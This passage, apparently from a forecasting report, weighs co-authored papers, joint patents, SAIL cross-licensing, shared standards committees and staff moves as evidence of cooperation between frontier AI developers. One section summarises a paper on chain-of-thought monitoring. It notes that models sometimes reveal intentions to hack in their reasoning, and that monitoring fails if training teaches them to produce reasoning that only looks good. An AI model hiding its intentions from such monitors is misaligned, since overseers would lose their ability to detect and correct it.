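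A fractional count by institution is probably the safest main measure for pairs of developers. A paper with authors from N institutions adds 1/(N − 1) to the count for each pair of them, so a paper by only two companies counts as 1. The plain number of joint papers should appear beside this count. If changing the weights changes the order of the ten pairs, the data are too sparse to rank them.

### Comparing the count with chance

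Two companies that publish a lot will share some papers even if neither has any special interest in the other. Full texts were available for about 2,300 of the conference safety papers mentioned above. Google DeepMind appears on at least 107 of them, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. If each company's papers were scattered at random among the 2,300, the expected number of joint papers would be:

- Google DeepMind and OpenAI: 107 × 74 / 2,300 = 3.4
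- Google DeepMind and Anthropic: 107 × 51 / 2,300 = 2.4
- Anthropic and OpenAI: 74 × 51 / 2,300 = 1.6

The useful figure for a forecast is the actual number of joint papers divided by the expected number. When the expected number is this low, chance can change that ratio a lot. If 1.6 joint papers are expected, there will be none about one time in five, and four or more about one time in twelve. A forecaster who found four joint papers by Anthropic and OpenAI would have more than twice the expected number but little evidence that the companies were close.

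The number of joint papers expected by chance is also the wrong baseline if companies rarely write with outsiders, because two developers that reach it may already be unusually close. Maganur and Kejriwal found that, in every major branch of AI they examined, universities and companies collaborated less than they would if partners were chosen at random.

Roytburg and Miller used two tests that help with this. In the first, they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors 1,000 times without changing the network, and counted how often this produced as much separation as they had found. In the second, they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of links the same. For developers, shuffling employers among authors would test whether a company's staff mostly write with each other. Rewiring suits the forecaster's question better, because it holds each company's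 number of outside links fixed and tests whether an unusual share of them go to one rival.

A paper with 41 authors contains 820 links between pairs of people. Rewiring those links one by one would treat a single decision to write together as 820 separate decisions. It is better to shuffle authors among papers, keeping fixed the number of authors on each paper and the number of papers each person wrote.

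### The Columbia network

The Columbia students wanted their network to represent the papers that people in AI safety consider essential, so they chose them by hand. They began with well-known works from 2015 to 2025 and found more through social media, two online forums and searches for prominent researchers. They then checked the list against a forum's selection of its best posts, recommended reading from a Berkeley research centre, a Harvard syllabus and the references in a textbook. The final list had 200 papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

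More than 95% of the authors belong to a single network, in which a chain of co-authors links any two people. Many of these chains run through people who listed different institutions on different papers. They make up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had changed jobs in mid-career, while fewer were students who had gone into industry after publishing at a university.

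Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more of the papers than any other institution, but they ranked well below the leading universities on eigenvector centrality, which is high when an institution has strong links to other well-connected institutions. The students concluded that the three companies were relatively insular. Figures from Strauss and colleagues also suggest that company researchers write more with people at their own institution than university researchers do. Crediting each institution only with its share of a paper's authors reduced the total for six universities by 41%, from 6,104 papers to 3,578, but reduced the total for five AI companies by only 29%, from 2,157 to 1,527.

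Insularity describes how little a company writes with outsiders in general, though, and a forecaster needs to know which companies work together. A developer can write almost entirely with its own staff and still write with one rival more than with the others. The researchers who connect different groups of co-authors are also a doubtful guide to relations between companies, since someone who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic links the two groups even if the companies have done nothing together.

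The students published these results to ask for corrections, and readers mostly objected to the choice of papers. One thought 200 papers were far too few and suggested adding all those from fellowship programmes, which pair newcomers with experienced researchers. MATS, the largest programme mentioned, had contributed to about 185 papers. The same reader suspected that such programmes made universities look more central than they are, because their mentors come from other institutions. The students agreed to check this, and noted that fellows might also be listing the universities where they were studying. They planned to compare their results with a larger, less selective collection. They had at first avoided searching by keyword because they feared it would distort their picture of a field whose members use such different vocabularies.

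Another reader said that the reading lists made the results reflect one community's idea of which papers are important, and suggested analysing citations as well as co-authorship. About 5,000 papers cite a single paper on the students' list. They replied that every hand-picked sample reflects somebody's opinion, and asked which people or institutions would balance theirs. They had considered citations, but a citation may be hostile, whereas co-authors have at least agreed to put their names to the same work. Citation counts for old and new papers are also hard to compare in a field that moves so fast.

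The objection that the list is too small matters most for pairs of developers. A list of influential papers probably over-represents large, famous collaborations and omits the routine joint work that would show two companies' staff in regular contact. But results from a larger collection might still depend on a few unusual papers. Among the 6,442 papers that Roytburg and Miller studied, 5% accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics researchers.

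### One paper with 41 authors

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) has 41 authors. Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A second system can read this reasoning and flag signs of bad intentions, which models sometimes state openly in phrases such as "Let's hack". The paper warns that developers could lose this way of monitoring models if they train them to produce reasoning that merely looks good, or build models that reason without words. It recommends that developers measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

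Eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one at Meta. None worked at xAI. This one paper therefore connects six of the ten possible pairs among these five frontier developers.

| Pair | Possible links between authors | Institution link, ln(1 + a × b) |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 66 | 4.20 |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 55 | 4.03 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 30 | 3.43 |
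| Google DeepMind and Meta | 11 | 2.48 |
| Meta and OpenAI | 6 | 1.95 |
| Anthropic and Meta | 5 | 1.79 |

Depending on the formula, a forecaster could count this paper as six joint papers between Google DeepMind and OpenAI or as one-fourteenth of one. The Columbia formula gives the two companies a link as strong as six two-author papers together would, at 0.69 each. Fractional counting gives each pair of institutions 1/14, or 0.07, because the authors come from 15 institutions, counting only the first that each author lists.

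The smaller figure seems closer to the truth for most of the signatories. The paper is a position paper, which sets out an argument and recommendations, and people can sign one after reading a draft. It also states that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily their employers'. But some of the signatories must have worked together more closely. The paper names three equal senior authors, Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic. A count limited to lead and senior authors would therefore keep the links among those three companies.

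The same three companies were planning the Standards Authority a year later, so the paper looks like a good predictor, but that result depends on very few people. All three cooperating pairs had the trace, as did three of the other seven, which join Meta to each of the three companies, so the likelihood ratio is 100% divided by 43%, or 2.3. If Meta's one author, Joshua Saxe, had not signed, none of the other seven pairs would have had the trace, and the paper would have predicted cooperation perfectly. If one xAI employee had also signed, all ten pairs would have had it, and the ratio would have been 1. Counting only senior authors also gives a perfect prediction, but anyone who adopts that rule now does so already knowing which pairs cooperated.

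The paper came out after Anthropic and OpenAI had begun testing each other's models, so it can't be used to predict those tests. When it was written, one lead author, Tomek Korbak, was at the UK AI Security Institute, and the other, Mikita Balesni, was at the research group Apollo Research. Another author, Jasmine Wang, was also at the Institute. All three later worked at OpenAI. A database that listed these three under their later employer would give OpenAI nine authors instead of six and raise the number of author links between OpenAI and Anthropic from 30 to 45.

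### Collaboration without a joint paper

Much collaboration never produces a shared paper. For *What do we measure by co-authorships?* (2002), Laudel interviewed scientists about whom they had worked with and what credit each person received. About half of the collaborations left no formal trace, and about a third appeared only in the acknowledgements. If both shares refer to the same set of collaborations, only about one in six led to co-authorship. Acknowledgements are worth collecting too, although thanking a rival's employee for comments is a weaker sign of cooperation than writing a paper with them.

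Katz and Martin (1997), in *What is Research Collaboration?*, call co-authorship no more than a partial indicator of collaboration. They add that institutions can appear to collaborate when no individuals have, as when an author with posts at two institutions writes a paper alone. Newman writes that a physics paper may have 1,000 authors, many of whom have never met.

Several kinds of safety cooperation don't require a joint paper. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes companies attacking each other's models to find weaknesses and developing standard safety tests together. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, but each wrote up its own results, so a count of joint papers misses the clearest case of direct cooperation between two developers.

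Secrecy makes the count harder to interpret. Strauss and colleagues describe AI companies as increasingly keeping research findings to themselves. One of Finke's readers thought that developers rarely publish work that improves their best models, though many still publish safety work. IAPS, a research institute, found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It notes that even in safety research, a company may have good reason to withhold details that would help people get around its safeguards.

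A change in one company's publication policy affects all four of its pairs. If Google made its researchers wait longer for permission to publish, its joint papers with all its rivals would become rarer, even if its staff talked to those rivals as often as before. Dividing by the number of joint papers expected from chance corrects for some of this, but it fails when a company publishes very little. If the expected number is 0.1, a forecaster learns almost nothing from finding no joint papers, and a single paper gives a ratio of ten.

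Closer cooperation could reduce the number of joint papers. Two companies that start sharing information about dangerous weaknesses under a confidentiality agreement, as members of the Frontier Model Forum have promised to do, may decide that it is too sensitive to publish. The absence of joint papers should therefore lower a forecast of cooperation only slightly, and a sudden fall in their number might mean either that relations have worsened or that the companies now share their findings privately.

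### Joint papers and later alliances

There appears to be no study, in pharmaceuticals or any other industry, of whether companies that write papers together are more likely to form an alliance afterwards. The alliance research described earlier mostly uses past alliances as evidence, and the large studies of AI papers look at universities and companies, or at safety and ethics, without tracking what pairs of companies did next. Yamauchi and Katsurai mention research on water-treatment membranes in which joint work between companies and universities grew alongside patent applications. That trend covers a whole field, so it cannot show whether the pairs that published together were the ones that later made agreements.

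A proper test would record each pair of companies' joint papers over, say, five years and then look for new alliances in the sixth. It would have to allow for how much each company publishes, how similar their research is and whether they had been partners before. Allowing for past partnerships is essential because partners often publish the results of their alliance. A study that ignored dates could find a strong correlation between joint papers and alliances entirely because alliances lead to papers.

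Until somebody does this, any likelihood ratio for joint papers is a judgement. Several small-team papers by the same two companies might justify a ratio of 1.2 or 1.3, since past alliances are a much stronger tie and only about double the odds in the most favourable study. With a base rate of 30%, a ratio of 1.25 raises the forecast to about 35%. A position paper with dozens of authors, including staff from both companies, warrants a ratio barely above 1.

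## Counting joint patents and cross-licences

Companies give up very little by writing a paper together, but co-owning a patent means each gives up some control over an invention, so a joint patent should be better evidence that they can work together. However, companies avoid sharing patents with competitors, and most frontier developers have few patents to share. A search for joint patents among the five will therefore probably find none, and that result should barely change a forecast.

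### Finding a joint patent

A patent names its inventors and also its applicants or owners, which are usually companies. A co-patent has at least two owners that are independent of each other, so the search should use the owners' names. *Knowledge and Networks* reasons that such a search produces few false matches, because a company that adds another applicant weakens its own claim to the invention. Most errors come from company names, later sales and slow publication.

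Large companies file patents under many names. Belderbos, Cassiman and colleagues collected the patents of 164 large European, American and Japanese companies for *Co-ownership of intellectual property* (2013). On average, 18% of a company's patents were under the name of a subsidiary or a variant of the parent's name. The researchers therefore listed each company's subsidiaries year by year, and ignored patents shared between two parts of the same group. This report counts Google and DeepMind as one company for patents, as it does for papers. A search for xAI's patents should also include its parent, SpaceX.

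Patents also change owners. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) counts 69 patent families in OpenAI's name, a family being all the filings that protect one invention in different countries or forms. OpenAI filed 49 of them, while 16 came from Rain, a chip start-up, and four from Rockset, a database company. Anthropic has about 17 families but filed only about one itself, and the oldest came from IBM. If a developer bought a start-up that already shared a patent with a rival, the records would show a joint patent between two companies that had never worked together. Counting a patent only if both companies were applicants when it was filed avoids this error.

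Patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after filing, and Belderbos and colleagues found that the European office took two to three years on average. Such delays help explain why OpenAI was still known for avoiding patents after it had begun filing them. In November 2024, LexisNexis' *Content Generating AI* (2024) reported that OpenAI appeared to have no published patents, although IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) had counted eleven publications that year by August.

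A search made in early December 2026 will miss most applications filed since June 2025. That period includes nearly everything the developers have done together on safety, apart from the Frontier Model Forum's early work. A back-test, which makes a forecast using only the data available before some past date, should date applications by when they were published. A joint application filed in January 2025 would normally have become public in July 2026, so a forecaster working in January 2026 could not have known about it.

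### Why companies share patents

Hagedoorn (2003) reports in *Sharing intellectual property rights* that companies and patent lawyers generally regard joint ownership as a second-best option, to be avoided if possible. Yet the number of joint patents had risen over the previous couple of decades. One reason, according to Belderbos and colleagues' summary of Hagedoorn's argument, is that partners in small, informal projects may find it hard to divide the results.

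American law makes companies reluctant to own patents jointly. Unless the owners agree otherwise, each owner of a US patent may use the invention and license it to anyone without the others' consent. If OpenAI and Google owned a patent jointly without such an agreement, Google could license it to xAI and OpenAI could not stop it. In Europe, an owner usually needs the other owners' consent to license a patent.

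Belderbos and colleagues interviewed ten patent managers about how they divide ownership of inventions from joint research. Partners typically agree in advance that inventions in one side's speciality will belong to that side. They share ownership of inventions that fall between their specialities, where nobody can predict whose invention it will be. Several managers thought that offering to share ownership builds trust, and one large company used such offers to reassure small partners. The managers worried much less about sharing ownership with universities, which rarely sell products, than with competitors.

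The researchers then examined 85,706 patents that the 164 companies applied for between 1996 and 2003, in industries including pharmaceuticals, chemicals and electronics. They sorted joint patents by type of partner. They classed Eli Lilly's patent with Shionogi, another drug company, as within one industry, and BASF's patent with DaimlerChrysler as between industries.

| Partner | Share of the companies' patents in a year | Link with the company's market value |
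|---|---|---|
| Same industry | 0.9–1.5% | About 10% lower |
| Different industry | 1.1–2.0% | Slightly higher, but uncertain |
| University | 0.1–0.2% | About 6 percentage points higher |

The last column shows how market value, relative to the book value of assets, differs between companies one standard deviation apart in their share of such patents. For patents shared with partners in the same industry, one standard deviation is about three percentage points. The researchers do not treat these links as causal, and companies with weaker technology seemed to share more patents within their own industry. Companies also built less on inventions they shared with a competitor. The estimates imply that their own later patents cited these about 28% less often than inventions they owned alone.

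A joint patent between rivals is therefore rare and probably costly, which makes it a hard signal to fake. But it may not signal goodwill, since Belderbos and colleagues mention research suggesting that shared patents can help companies collude in selling their products.

### How much cooperation patents miss

In *Identifying Cooperation for Innovation*, Fritsch, Piontek and Titze (2019) compared joint patents with joint papers and publicly funded research projects in six German regions from 2000 to 2010. They identified 1,940 participants, including 1,111 companies, and 27,434 links between participants in the same region.

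| Record | Share of companies that appear in it | Share of companies' links that it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Joint patents | 39.4% | 43.9% |
| Joint papers | 29.5% | 53.4% |
| Funded joint projects | 46.1% | 50.4% |
| All three | 2.4% | 14.4% |

Two-thirds of the companies' links appeared in only one of the three records, while 99% of the universities' links appeared in all three. A method that works well for universities may therefore miss most of what companies do.

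Even 43.9% is too high to apply to AI developers. The total omits cooperation that left none of the three records. The patent figure also includes inventors who appeared on the patents of two different organisations, but who may only have changed jobs. Most of the links in the study also involved a university or a public research institute, and two competing companies have more reason to keep their work secret and less reason to share a patent.

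The count also depends on the database. Fritsch and colleagues used the German patent office's records because a widely used international database contained only about 53% as many patents for the same regions and years.

### What the developers own

IFI Claims' *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) gives the American filing figures below and Google's worldwide total. The other worldwide figures come from IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026).

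| Developer | US AI applications, 2025 | Worldwide, 2025 | Total holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 671 | 1,672 | A large collection |
| Meta | Not reported | Not reported | Thousands of AI patents |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 | 69 families, 49 of its own |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 | About 17 families, about one of its own |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | None |

Patent totals vary widely with the unit counted. GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* credits OpenAI with 140 patents, 46 of them granted, while PatentVest estimates that OpenAI's 69 patent families contain only 34 to 36 distinct inventions. Lumenci counts 61 patents for Anthropic across eight jurisdictions, most of them acquired. Anthropic's seven American applications in one year are also hard to reconcile with a single family of its own, unless some of them extend patents it bought.

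Nobody seems to have reported a patent that belongs to two of the five developers. But the firms that publish patent counts are mostly interested in how many patents each company owns, and may not have looked for joint owners.

The subjects of OpenAI's patents are another reason to expect few joint patents. PatentVest read all of OpenAI's patents and found none on model design, training recipes or alignment methods (ways to make a model behave as intended). Most cover products, such as software that lets a model operate a computer. OpenAI had published some of its most important training methods years earlier, so no one can patent them now, and it keeps others secret. If two developers invented a better safety test together, they would probably publish it or keep it confidential.

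### Why finding none means little

Suppose that a forecaster checks 300 of a developer's filings and finds none shared with a particular rival. The rule of three gives a quick upper limit on how often the two companies share patents:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of filings checked

If a search of 300 filings finds no joint patents, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1 in 100. This limit is the rate at which a search would still have a 5% chance of finding none. If the rate is p, the chance of finding no joint patent in n filings is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

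A limit of 1 in 100 may be no lower than the rate at which cooperating companies share patents. In the data from Belderbos and colleagues, large companies shared about 1% of their patents with all the other companies in their industry combined, so the share for any one rival must usually have been much smaller. At a rate of 1.2% for the whole industry, OpenAI's 49 patent families would be expected to include 0.6 of a joint patent, with a 55% chance of none.

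A joint patent would appear in both companies' holdings, so the company with fewer filings sets the limit for each pair.

| Pairs | Filings by the smaller holder | Highest plausible rate if a search finds none |
|---|---|---|
| xAI with any of the other four | 0 | No limit |
| Anthropic with Google, Meta or OpenAI | 8 (worldwide, 2025) | 31% |
| OpenAI with Google or Meta | 49 families | 6% |
| Google with Meta | At least 1,000 | 0.3% or less |

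The shortcut is inaccurate with only eight filings, so the table uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/8). All these limits are also somewhat too low, because the rule assumes that filings are independent and companies often file the same invention several times. An empty search is therefore almost no evidence for seven of the ten pairs, including two of the three that are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI would need 3,000 filings to bring its limit down to 1 in 1,000, which would take about 86 years at its 2025 rate.

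Finding no joint patents therefore has little effect on a forecast. Suppose that cooperating developers share one patent in 500 with each other and other pairs share one in 1,000. Among 49 filings, the chance of finding none is 91% for a cooperating pair and 95% for another pair, a likelihood ratio of 0.95. With a base rate of 30%, the forecast falls to 29%. Finding at least one joint patent would have a ratio of about 1.95 and raise the forecast to about 46%. The two rates are invented, but with any pair of rates this low, finding none would change the forecast much less than finding one.

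### Comparing citations

Patents can also show how similar two companies' research is, even if the companies share none. Every US patent has to cite the earlier patents closest to it. In *Network Positions and Propensities to Collaborate* (1998), the study of crowding in the semiconductor industry mentioned earlier, Stuart treated two companies as close if their patents cited the same earlier ones:

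overlap of A with B = earlier patents cited by both / earlier patents cited by A

The score for a pair of developers, A and B, is the fraction of A's cited patents that B also cites plus the fraction of B's cited patents that A also cites. If OpenAI's patents cited 200 earlier patents, Google's cited 5,000 and 50 were on both lists, the score would be 50/200 + 50/5,000, or 0.26.

Stuart calculated these scores for 150 semiconductor companies from about 50,000 US patents, basing each score on the previous five years' patents. Trade magazines, news databases and companies' filings with the US securities regulator showed which pairs then formed an alliance to develop or exchange technology. There were 544 alliances in 58,973 pair-years (a pair-year is one pair observed for one year). In 1991, for example, 97 of 9,316 possible pairs formed an alliance.

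Pairs of companies that formed an alliance had an average overlap of 0.11, compared with 0.018 for other pairs. Much of this sixfold difference disappears once the model controls for the companies' sales, their past alliances and whether both had patents. In the simplest version of the model, raising an average pair's overlap from 0.018 to 0.11 increases its chance of an alliance in a given year by only about a fifth, from roughly 0.9% to 1.1%. One earlier alliance between the two companies more than doubles that chance.

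Stuart also estimated how the number of alliances a company formed was related to its crowding and prestige. Crowding is a company's total overlap with all the others, and prestige is its share of all citations to the industry's patents. A company one standard deviation higher on crowding formed alliances at 1.22 times the rate, and a company one standard deviation higher on prestige formed them at 1.25 times the rate. Overlap mattered less for pairs that included a highly cited company, perhaps because such companies can use research unlike their own.

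Patent overlap measures similarity, which can arise without any contact between the companies, so it fits the common-cause explanation. It would also work badly for frontier developers, because a company without patents scores zero with everyone. xAI would look unlike the other four although it sells much the same product. OpenAI's patents mostly cover products, so a high overlap with Google might mean only that both companies sell similar assistants.

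### Cross-licences and pledges

Cross-licences are harder to find than joint patents, because companies don't have to register them publicly and usually keep the terms secret. Some surface in press releases, trade magazines, court cases or the filings that companies make when they sell shares to the public. Both sides' filings are worth checking. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that a contract for Anthropic to use xAI's computers, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, was revealed in SpaceX's filing, not Anthropic's.

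A licence is also ambiguous evidence of cooperation. Stuart left one-way licences out of the main analysis because chipmakers often granted them to make a product the industry standard or to satisfy customers who wanted a second supplier. Companies may also license each other just to avoid patent suits. A cross-licence can even work against the public, as US prosecutors alleged the carmakers' 1955 agreement on pollution controls did.

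The clearest public example in AI is the Shared AI License Foundation, or SAIL, launched on 8 April 2026. Anthropic and Meta founded it with Microsoft, IBM and Genentech. Scherer's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (2026) reports that each member lets the others use its patents for building and training foundation models, the large general models behind products such as Claude. The licence excludes hardware, user interfaces and applications. Members pay $25,000 a year and no royalties. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not joined by then, and Scherer's *Microsoft’s Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (2026) says SAIL was still looking for members in late May.

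Anthropic and Meta are thus the only pair of frontier developers with this trace, and they are not among the three pairs planning the Standards Authority. The likelihood ratio is zero, because none of the three cooperating pairs has the trace and one of the other seven does, but one pair is too little evidence to conclude that sharing patents prevents cooperation on safety. The trace also can't be fairly tested against the mutual tests of 2025 or the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, because SAIL began after both.

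The licence is a weak tie, since a company can join for a small fee without negotiating with any particular member. Anthropic also risks little by joining. Scherer reports that about 41% of Anthropic's patents would probably qualify, but they make up only 0.3% of all the qualifying patents in SAIL, while IBM's make up 60%. But the founders worked on the plan for about a year and now form the board, so people at Anthropic and Meta have had reason to meet. A forecaster should count that contact as a shared committee seat, and not again as a patent tie.

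OpenAI has made unilateral promises about its patents. Its founders wrote in 2015 that any patents would be "shared with the world", according to LexisNexis. OpenAI made a narrower pledge on 11 October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI promises to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party does not threaten or sue OpenAI, help others to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

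OpenAI could read the last condition broadly enough to cover even ordinary competition. *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), by the patent law firm MBHB, argues that the exceptions leave little of the promise. It is also uncertain whether a court would enforce it. According to *OpenAI's patent pledge*, the first court ruling on how to interpret such pledges came in a British case with Moderna on one side and Pfizer and BioNTech on the other. The more basic problem for forecasting is that OpenAI made the same offer to everyone, so the pledge doesn't show which rivals it is more likely to cooperate with.

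### Patent records worth looking for

The most informative record would be a patent on a safety method, filed jointly by two developers and naming inventors from both. The inventors' names would show that staff had worked together, and the joint filing would show that both companies had accepted the legal risks of sharing. As with joint papers, a patent on another subject would be weaker evidence.

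A licence between two named developers could be nearly as useful if it covered safety tools, especially if one of them gave up income or an advantage by granting it. If Google patented a good way to detect a model's attempts to deceive its users, and licensed it free to OpenAI while charging other companies, it would be giving up income to help one particular rival. A licence signed to settle a patent suit would be much weaker evidence, because settling also saves the companies further legal fees.

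A joint patent or a cross-licence between two developers might justify a likelihood ratio of about 2, the figure for a past alliance in the most favourable study. Joint membership of a scheme like SAIL justifies a ratio only slightly above 1, and a pledge to the whole world a ratio of exactly 1. If a search finds neither a joint patent nor a cross-licence, the ratio should be no lower than about 0.95 for any pair that includes Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. Google and Meta have enough patents that an empty search should lower the ratio a little more.

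## Following shared committees and staff who change employer

Joint patents are too rare among AI developers to be much use to a forecaster. Shared committee seats and staff moves are far more common, and both give people knowledge of two companies. Researchers have also checked whether firms linked in either way went on to form alliances.

### Committees and the alliances that follow

In the 1990s, engineers from rival mobile phone companies met every few weeks to write the standards that let one company's handset work on another's network. Lori Rosenkopf, a management professor at the Wharton School, suspected that these meetings led to alliances. An early version of her research, described in the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, covered 87 cellular firms from 1991 to 1995. She got attendance data from *Communications Standards Review*, a trade publication, and alliance data from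 a commercial database. Of the 87 firms, 67 attended at least one committee and 60 formed at least one alliance. Firms that met others more often formed more alliances.

Rosenkopf calls the process "bottom-up". Engineers like to discuss technical problems, even with competitors, and they notice where two firms' strengths fit together. They then suggest an alliance to their managers, who negotiate it. This adds a step to the channel explanation, because the engineers also have to persuade their managers.

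A large firm may attend many meetings and sign many alliances without the meetings causing the alliances, so a forecaster needs evidence about pairs of firms. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Wagner and Goossen, 2018) cites the finished study, published by Rosenkopf, Metiu and George in 2001, as showing that personal bonds between specialists at standards meetings predict new alliances.

A later study of the same industry offers a good way to measure contact between two firms. For each meeting, Dokko and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Social Capital for Hire*, took the smaller of the two firms' delegations, then added up the results:

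contact between A and B = sum over all meetings of min(people from A, people from B)

In 1996 Alltel sent one person to each of three meetings and Bellcore sent four people to each, so their contact was 3. The rule stops a company from looking close to everyone just because it sends many people. It still assumes that people in the same room talk to each other, which is doubtful in the larger meetings. Meetings averaged 26 people, and the largest had 99.

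The total also has to be divided by the number of meetings held, or every pair of firms will seem to be growing closer when committees meet more often. Rosenkopf's committees held 16 meetings in 1991 and 47 in 1995. The average firm's attendance rose from about 6 meetings to nearly 14, but its share of the meetings fell from 37% to 29%.

### Who joins whom

Firms prefer to work with people they already know. *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting* (Bar and Leiponen, 2013) studied the 3GPP, the international body that wrote one of the main standards for third-generation mobile phones. Its members drafted each new feature in a small temporary committee, usually of four or five firms, which lasted about 13 months. The study followed 44 firms through 64 of these committees between 2000 and 2003 and recorded which of them joined each one.

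On average, a firm joined a committee about 12% of the time. Each committee member that the firm had not worked with before cut its odds of joining by 77%, which would lower a 12% chance to about 3%. Each new indirect contact, meaning a partner of one of these new partners, raised the odds by 17%. It would therefore take about nine indirect contacts to offset one unfamiliar member (0.23 × 1.17⁹ is about 0.94), or closer to 14 in a second version of the model.

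The preference for familiar partners would favour further cooperation among AI developers that already share a committee. But Bar and Leiponen also found that firms were more likely to join when their patents differed from those of the firm that had proposed the work, apparently because they hoped to learn something. Frontier developers have less to learn from one another than a chipmaker and a network operator do, which would make them less likely to join each other's work.

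Taking part in informal bodies can also lead firms to contribute more to formal ones. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) found that firms in industry consortia, which are private groups with a common technical interest, went on to contribute more to the 3GPP's specifications. To test whether membership caused this, Leiponen used a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms, which both changed which firms met each other. Contacts made in consortia also helped firms get changes into specifications already under way. *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (Delcamp and Leiponen, 2012), which covers 32 wireless consortia, found that firms that had met in one were more likely to cite each other's patents in later inventions essential to the standard.

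A firm can join a committee without wanting it to succeed. In *Do Ties Really Bind*, Ranganathan and Rosenkopf examined 14 years of votes in a committee that sets standards for the computer industry. Firms at the centre of the network of research alliances opposed new standards less than others did, while those at the centre of the network of commercial alliances, which exist to sell current technology, opposed them more. The strongest opposition came from firms that were central in the commercial network but marginal in the research one, presumably because a new standard threatened products they were already selling. Because decisions needed consensus, even a few such firms could cause delay.

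A forecaster should therefore count research ties and commercial ties separately. Anthropic's contract to use xAI's computers, for instance, gives the two companies a reason to stay on good terms but is not evidence that either would vote for a strict safety standard.

### The technical bodies of AI

Besides the Frontier Model Forum, four bodies are worth checking. MLCommons writes benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and set up a safety working group in October 2023. The Coalition for Secure AI develops methods for protecting AI systems from attack. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for recording where an image or video came from. The Agentic AI Foundation looks after open standards for AI agents, including one from Anthropic for connecting models to outside tools and one from OpenAI for giving instructions to coding agents.

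| Body | Frontier developers named | Pairs planning the Standards Authority that share it | Other pairs that share it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons safety working group, at its launch in October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 3 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 2.3 |
| Coalition for Secure AI, at its launch in July 2024 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 | No upper limit |
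| C2PA steering committee, by September 2024 | Google, Meta, OpenAI | 1 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 1.2 |
| Agentic AI Foundation, at its launch in December 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 | No upper limit |

The Coalition for Secure AI and the Agentic AI Foundation both began with exactly the three developers that were planning a joint standards body in September 2026. There are only ten ways to choose three companies from five, so a random roster of three would match one time in ten. The C2PA's roster also had three names and did not match. As with the 41-author paper, one more name could change the result. If Meta joined either of the matching bodies, that body's ratio would drop to 2.3.

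A simpler explanation for the match is that some companies habitually join groups. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI join most of them, while xAI appears on none of the four lists. This habit would produce both the shared seats and the planned Authority, even if nobody met through the committees. Commercial interest also explains some of the membership, since customers want their software to work with every company's agents.

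Membership alone may involve no more than a fee and a logo on a website. Of the 338 members that the 3GPP had in 2000, only 62, or 18%, joined any of its drafting committees over the next few years. Most of the others probably wanted early news of the technology. The AI bodies may well have a similar share of silent members, so the forecaster should look for evidence of work:

- minutes that list who attended
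- the names of a working group's chairs and a document's editors
- the change history of open standards, which shows who wrote each passage

Editors matter because they usually write much of the text. Dokko and Rosenkopf used the number of documents a firm edited as a measure of its influence. If an Anthropic engineer and a Google engineer edit the same security guide for a year, they will know each other far better than two vice-presidents whose companies sponsor the same conference.

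A committee's subject also matters. Joint work in MLCommons' safety group is close to the kind of cooperation a forecaster wants to predict, whereas a committee on image labels mostly shows that the companies can agree on a file format.

As a rough judgement, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 for shared committee membership and perhaps 1.3 for a year or more of joint work in the same small group.

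### Hires and the alliances that follow

Drug companies provide the best test of staff moves. Wagner and Goossen followed 42 of the largest from 1990 to 2005. They looked for inventors whose names appeared on one company's patents and later on a rival's, then checked these apparent moves by hand against online profiles and publications. The checks removed many errors. Some German professors, for example, had worked with Bayer, BASF and Boehringer Ingelheim separately and appeared on all three companies' patents without changing jobs.

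The researchers then asked whether a company that had hired a rival's inventors in the previous five years was more likely to form an alliance with that rival. They separated joint research from the broader group of development alliances, which also includes sharing existing technology, and from licences, which let one company use another's technology.

| Inventors hired from the rival in the past five years | Pair-years | New joint research alliance | Any new development alliance | New licence |
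|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,274 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| At least one (2.55 on average) | 3,228 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Likelihood ratio of a hire | | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The last row is calculated from the others. About 44% of the pair-years with a new research alliance came after a hire, compared with 28% of those without one, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. The yearly rate of new alliances doubles after a hire, but the ratio is lower because hires were common.

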